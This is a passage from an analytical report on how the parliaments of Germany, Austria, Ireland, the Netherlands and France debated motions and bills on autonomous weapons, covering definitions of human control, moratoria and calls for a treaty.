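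The Bundestag held the debate on 31 January 2020, as the last item of the day's sitting. According to its *Stenografischer Bericht* (2020), members debated both Green motions and a Left party motion for a German moratorium. The Greens' call for a treaty was defeated.

The governing parties had practical reasons to vote no even if they meant what they had promised. They had promised a goal without specifying a method, and the German government regarded a political declaration as a step towards new law. The moratorium would also have bound Germany at once, with no guarantee that other countries would follow. German coalition parties also normally vote together against opposition motions, even ones they partly agree with. The Greens were right, however, that a declaration was much less than most people would understand by a ban.

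### What counts as an autonomous weapon in Germany?

The Bundestag had also commissioned a study from its office for technology assessment. *Autonome Waffensysteme* (2020), by Reinhard Grünwald and Christoph Kehl, appeared in October, nine months after the vote. It explains why definitions cause so much trouble. Governments assume that whatever a definition covers may later be banned, so they tend to propose definitions that suit their own interests.

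Grünwald and Kehl concluded that autonomous weapons in the strict sense did not exist yet. They defined these as armed, unmanned systems that can pursue a goal in a complex, changing environment without any human control. They also described the Israeli loitering munitions Harpy and Harop, which search an area for radar signals and dive onto the source. Israel developed Harpy in the 1990s, and it already counts as an autonomous weapon under the broader definition in the Geneva experts' draft.

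Under the strict definition, the coalition can keep its promise to reject autonomous weapons without giving up anything it might want to buy, but the broader definition would rule out a type of weapon that has been on the market for decades.

Grünwald and Kehl also thought it far too simple to require a "human in the loop" who triggers the weapon. They set out a fuller version, favoured by many campaigners and some governments, with three conditions: the operator must have adequate information about the aim, context and effects of the attack, a human must actively start it, and those responsible must be answerable for the consequences. An operator who approves a new target every few seconds may well fail the first condition, while a commander who knows that only enemy tanks are in the area could arguably meet all three. The conditions are clearer than the phrase "meaningful human control",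 but they don't necessarily lead to a stricter rule.

In the study, Grünwald and Kehl take Altmann's concern about military stability seriously. Autonomous weapons on both sides could react to each other so fast that a crisis turned into a war before anyone had decided to start one, which they call a "flash war". They are less convinced that such weapons would make wars more frequent. A government may be more willing to attack if none of its soldiers are at risk, but much less so if the enemy can hit back just as hard.

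### The combat aircraft

In June 2021 the Left party connected the issue to the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a European project for a new combat aircraft that would fly with drones. On 23 June the Bundestag's budget and defence committees were due to vote on an agreement that would commit Germany to more than €4.5 billion.

The day before, *Projekt Luftkampfsystem FCAS stoppen* (Pflüger, Neu and colleagues, 2021) called on the government to abandon the project. Pflüger, Neu and colleagues argued that humans would no longer make every decision to use weapons in the planned system, and that this undermined the Geneva talks, in which Germany was taking part. Unlike the Greens, they didn't cite the European Parliament. They also wanted the whole Bundestag to have a say, not just the two committees, because the project could eventually cost hundreds of billions of euros.

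The motion didn't stop the project, but the Left had chosen a better moment than the Greens, since a parliament has more power over a weapon while it can still refuse to fund it. The motion's second demand, that Germany declare a moratorium on developing and buying autonomous weapons until the UN negotiations on a ban had succeeded, was harder to accept. Governments still haven't agreed to negotiate a ban, so the moratorium would be in force today, with no foreseeable end.

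## What have the parliaments of Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands and France asked of their governments?

Austria's parliament asked its government to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, which the government was already doing almost three years earlier. In Ireland, senators want to ban the weapons under criminal law, which would go well beyond the government's policy. Two committees of the French National Assembly have asked for treaty talks and for a clearer account of what autonomy France accepts in its own weapons.

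### Austria

Austrian diplomats called for a ban on autonomous weapons at the UN in April 2018. That August, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a binding instrument to keep the essential functions of weapons under human control. Foreign minister Alexander Schallenberg repeated the call for a ban at the UN General Assembly in September 2019 and announced a conference in Vienna for 2021. These steps appear in the *Bericht des Ausschusses für Menschenrechte*, a report by the human rights committee of the Nationalrat, the lower house of Austria's parliament.

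The committee was considering a motion that Ewa Ernst-Dziedzic of the Greens and Gudrun Kugler of the conservative ÖVP had introduced in November 2020. Their parties governed together at the time, so the motion had much better prospects than the ones the German Greens had tabled in opposition. Ernst-Dziedzic and Kugler gave the government's diplomacy as one of their reasons and essentially asked for more of it. They also cited the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the Bundestag's office for technology assessment, but not the European Parliament.

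The National Council adopted the resolution unanimously on 24 February 2021 (Nationalrat, *Abstimmung über die Tagesordnungspunkte 37 und 38*, 2021). *Verbot von autonomen Waffensystemen ohne menschliche Kontrolle* (Nationalrat, 2021), the text of the resolution, asks the government to press at the UN for a ban on autonomous weapons without comprehensive human control. It also asks for stronger initiatives against the risks that AI poses to human rights, the rule of law and democracy.

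The most specific request was that the European Defence Fund continue to exclude weapons that could select and attack targets without human control. The Austrian wording is broader than the EU's own rule, adopted two months later. It isn't limited to strikes against humans, and it clearly covers a loitering munition with both an autonomous and a human-controlled setting.

One speaker in the debate, whom the social democratic SPÖ applauded, went further than the resolution, which contains no national ban. According to the Nationalrat (2021), the speaker called for Austria to ban the development, production, sale, transit and possession of fully autonomous weapons, partly because they could be used against Austria's own population.

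Katharina Kucharowits of the SPÖ, then in opposition, returned to the subject with a motion in October 2023. In February 2024 all five parties in the National Council, including the far-right FPÖ, backed a joint motion based on hers (SPÖ-Parlamentsklub, 2024). Members adopted it on 17 April 2024, again unanimously (Nationalrat, 2024).

In this second resolution, the Nationalrat's *Einsatz für eine internationale Regulierung von tödlichen autonomen Waffensystemen* (2024), members asked the government to keep pressing for a binding international instrument. The instrument should clearly prohibit weapons that armies can't use in line with international law and ethical principles and under sufficient human control. Members also wanted all nuclear powers to commit to keeping nuclear weapons under human control, and wanted a binding addition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty to follow.

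The sponsors' fairly broad idea of control probably helped. In the Nationalrat's *Bericht des Außenpolitischen Ausschusses*, the foreign affairs committee's report, they accepted that someone could exercise control either by setting the limits of an operation in advance or by stepping in effectively when necessary. A commander who lets a munition choose among enemy tanks in the desert could well be exercising control in the first way, so a party that wanted to buy such weapons could vote yes too.

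During the debate, Minnich (2024), an ÖVP member, described the 2021 resolution as a clear basis for Austria's position and its efforts abroad. Austria had already taken that position in 2018, so the resolution can't fully explain it, but it may have helped Austria's later efforts. In 2023 Austria and 27 other states introduced the first UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and 164 countries voted for it that November.

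Austria then hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024, less than two weeks after the National Council's second vote. The vote meant that Schallenberg, who had taken part in the committee's discussion of the motion, could open the conference with the support of every party in parliament. The vote can't have prompted the conference, because such an event takes months to prepare.

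Kucharowits (2024) was less satisfied than Minnich. She complained that very little had happened since 2021, including at the European level, and that the EU's AI Act left out the military. She also mentioned in passing that the European Parliament had taken a position in favour of a ban. Neither of the two committee reports refers to the European Parliament.

Shortly after the Greens left the government, Stögmüller (2025), in *Nationales Verbot von Vollautonomen Waffensystemen*, asked for an Austrian law against developing, owning or buying fully autonomous weapons. He also wanted other European states to declare moratoria, and the Council to adopt a common position in favour of an international ban. He didn't mention that the European Parliament had asked for a common position in 2018.

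In June 2026 the Greens tried again. In *Einsatz gegen Vollautonome Waffensysteme*, Stögmüller and Disoski (2026) dropped the moratoria and asked the government to use Austria's seat on the UN Security Council to work for a ban. They called a national ban the logical next step after a 2024 pledge that 47 members of the National Council had signed. But the signatories had promised to support new international law, and the Belgian debates showed that politicians can want a treaty without wanting their own country to act alone.

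The law the Greens want would also be narrower than its title suggests. It would cover weapons that operate unpredictably and select human targets by themselves. A munition that predictably targets only tanks would probably stay legal.

### Ireland

In December 2023 Ireland's government told the Oireachtas, the Irish parliament, that humans must make the decisions about using force and that nobody should develop, deploy or use systems that don't incorporate human control (Oireachtas, 2023). By April 2026 Ireland was one of more than 70 countries calling for a treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *Opening Statement to Oireachtas Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The organisation wanted the treaty to prohibit weapons that target people and those that inherently operate without meaningful human control, and to regulate the rest.

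Irish senators first tried to legislate on autonomous weapons through export controls. The Oireachtas' *Control of Exports Bill 2023* (2023) records a debate in the Seanad, the upper house, on 11 October 2023. The amendments would have stopped ministers from authorising the export or transit of military and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that work, or could work, by "automated means". The senators defined this as any algorithm or automated system that uses data processing to make decisions or suggest information, which covers a great deal of ordinary electronics.

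The minister of state said he agreed with the sentiment of many of the amendments but would not accept them. Export controls rely on detailed technical lists, which experts update regularly, and he feared that naming one technology in the law would make it harder to keep up with new ones. He also said that Ireland was leading a unified EU response on autonomous weapons. The senators withdrew the amendments without a vote.

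Four independent senators, Alice-Mary Higgins, Lynn Ruane, Eileen Flynn and Frances Black, returned with a much more targeted proposal on 27 May 2026. The Oireachtas' *Prohibition of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Bill 2026* (2026) would make it a crime to test, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, sell, transfer or use an autonomous weapon. The maximum penalty would be ten years in prison and a fine of €1 million. The state could not invest public money in such weapons, even indirectly. Soldiers and police could handle them only to seize, disable or destroy them, or to train in making them safe.

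Under this definition, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human has set its targets or the parameters of a target profile. Most parliaments have left open whether such a weapon is autonomous. The commander in the desert would therefore be committing a crime under Irish law, although the Austrian resolution would probably allow what she does.

The definition may be too broad. Despite the word "lethal" in the title, it covers any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, and "attack" includes damaging or neutralising a target. It makes no exception for systems that shoot down incoming missiles, although the European Parliament deliberately excluded such systems in 2018. The text would therefore prevent Ireland from buying an air defence system with an automatic mode, or from letting an ally move one through Irish waters.

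The bill also covers components, which was one of the minister of state's concerns when the Seanad debated it on 17 June 2026. A camera made for a farm drone may work just as well in a munition, and the senators hadn't specified whether a supplier has to know what the buyer will build. Higgins replied that Ireland shouldn't be able to say it had only sent the Lego and somebody else had put the weapon together (Oireachtas, 2026). She was open to amending the definitions.

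Higgins argued that Irish diplomats would be in a stronger position in the treaty talks if their parliament was already working on an ambitious law. She worried that states would weaken the meaning of human control, and she didn't want a gap in the law while they negotiated for years. Ireland was also about to chair the Council of the EU during talks on the next long-term budget, research funding and a new security strategy. She wanted the government to use that role to keep EU money away from autonomous weapons.

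The first argument is plausible but hard to test. In October 2026 Ireland joined six other states in proposing a protocol to the CCW, but it had supported a treaty before the bill was introduced. The point about EU money is more practical, because the Council has a say in the conditions for EU defence spending.

At the end of the debate the Seanad agreed to the bill's second stage, accepting its general principles. Nobody asked for a count, so there is no record of who was for or against it. A decision on a proposed law goes further than a debate or a question to a minister, but the hardest stages were still to come. Senators had to go through the bill section by section, starting on 23 June, and the Dáil, the lower house, would then have to pass it too. Irish governments quite often let an opposition bill through its second stage and then leave it in committee.

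### The Netherlands

Two Dutch government advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV), did much of the work on definitions. In a joint report in October 2015, they argued that humans can exercise meaningful control in a "wider loop", in which someone decides to deploy the weapon knowing the target criteria and the circumstances, but doesn't have to approve each attack. They advised against a moratorium, and the government agreed with them in 2016.

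Their definition also required that nobody could stop the attack after launch. A loitering munition that chose its own targets would therefore not count as autonomous if an operator could still stop it. The EPP took a similar position in the European Parliament three years later.

In December 2021 the councils recommended an international ban on fully autonomous weapons and rules for partially autonomous ones. The Netherlands joined France, Germany and other European states in proposing such a two-tier approach in Geneva in 2022. Because the approach concerns what the rules should contain, a government can support it without deciding whether to put them in a treaty.

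### France

In 2018 France's government wanted only a political declaration. In May 2026 Pierre Pribetich and other socialist members of the National Assembly, the lower house, proposed a resolution in favour of a treaty. The Assembly's European affairs committee adopted the resolution on 17 June.

The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de résolution européenne en faveur d’un traité juridiquement contraignant* (2026) is a "European resolution", a form that lets French members of parliament tell the government what they want on EU matters without binding it. In it, the committee asked the government to put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the EU institutions and to promote the opening of negotiations at the CCW conference in November. It also called for a separate conference where like-minded states would declare their intention to start negotiating. None of the requests includes the common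 European position mentioned in the title.

The committee listed the European Parliament's resolutions of 2018 and 2021 among the texts it relied on. It gave only their dates and didn't quote or discuss them.

The committee excluded from its definition lethal weapons that integrate some autonomy (SALIA), a large group that French policy distinguishes from fully autonomous lethal weapons (SALA). Pribetich (2026) explains in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires européennes* that France rejects SALA because they can change the framework for their own use or attack without human validation. A SALIA operates within limits that the army has set in advance, and a human makes the final decision to attack. The committee considered the regulated use of SALIA acceptable.

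Under this distinction, the loitering munition is a SALIA in its human-controlled mode and a SALA in its autonomous mode, so changing the setting changes its category. The Geneva experts' draft would cover it in both modes. The French committee quoted the experts' definition but added that it didn't cover systems under human control, which may well exclude the munition.

In his report, Pribetich himself calls the criterion excessively formal and easy to get around. Once there is a legal threshold, states have a reason to build weapons that stay just below it and can quickly become more autonomous in a war. He compares such states, with some reservations, to countries that stay just short of having nuclear weapons. The objection is strong, but the exclusion remained in the text that his committee adopted.

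The foreign affairs committee took up the resolution on 15 July. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 80* (2026), Aurélien Saintoul of the left-wing LFI was worried that France's defence ethics committee had become more flexible. The ethics committee had distinguished SALA from SALIA in 2021, but he said that in 2025 it recommended being able to vary the degree of automation with the circumstances. Jean-Louis Roumégas of the Greens also found French doctrine unclear on this point. The European affairs committee had already asked the government to clarify its position publicly.

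Saintoul didn't think a human in the loop was enough either. According to research he cited, humans sometimes took only twenty seconds to approve a strike on targets proposed by Lavender and Gospel, two programs used by the Israeli army. Because a human approves each strike, these programs aren't autonomous weapons under the Geneva draft, and the Irish bill wouldn't ban them.

Pribetich tried to deal with such cases by asking for "effective" human control. He meant that a person must understand the system well enough, be able to monitor its results and detect errors, have the time and means to intervene, and have the power to change or stop what it does. The time requirement is the most useful addition, since an operator with twenty seconds would often not meet it. He gave this explanation in the debate, but the resolution itself mentions effective human control without defining it.

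Members from the far right to the far left supported the text, for different reasons. Michel Guiniot of the far-right Rassemblement national regretted that a European doctrine would dilute France's position. He and Pribetich wanted to add "lethal" to the title, which Guiniot said would leave France free to develop autonomous equipment to support its troops. Vincent Ledoux, from President Macron's party, asked how a treaty could avoid binding only the states that were already convinced. Pribetich replied that negotiating was the government's job and that the Assembly should just state what it wanted. This described their roles fairly but didn't answer Ledoux's question. Four months later, Russia and the United States blocked binding rules in Geneva.

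Pribetich, a former member of the European Parliament, hoped that the Parliament would take up the Assembly's position and adopt a much stronger one of its own, as it had in 2018 and 2021. He didn't mention that in January 2026 the Parliament had passed two long resolutions on defence without asking for a treaty.

The committee adopted the amended text unanimously among those who voted, though the minutes list only twelve members as present. Alain David, who chaired the meeting, explained that the full Assembly could debate the text if someone asked within 15 clear days of its publication to put it on the plenary agenda. Otherwise, he said, it would become the Assembly's resolution without a vote in the chamber. Pribetich said he hoped for a debate. The minutes end before the 15-day deadline, so they show that two committees approved the text but not whether anyone asked to put it on the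 agenda.
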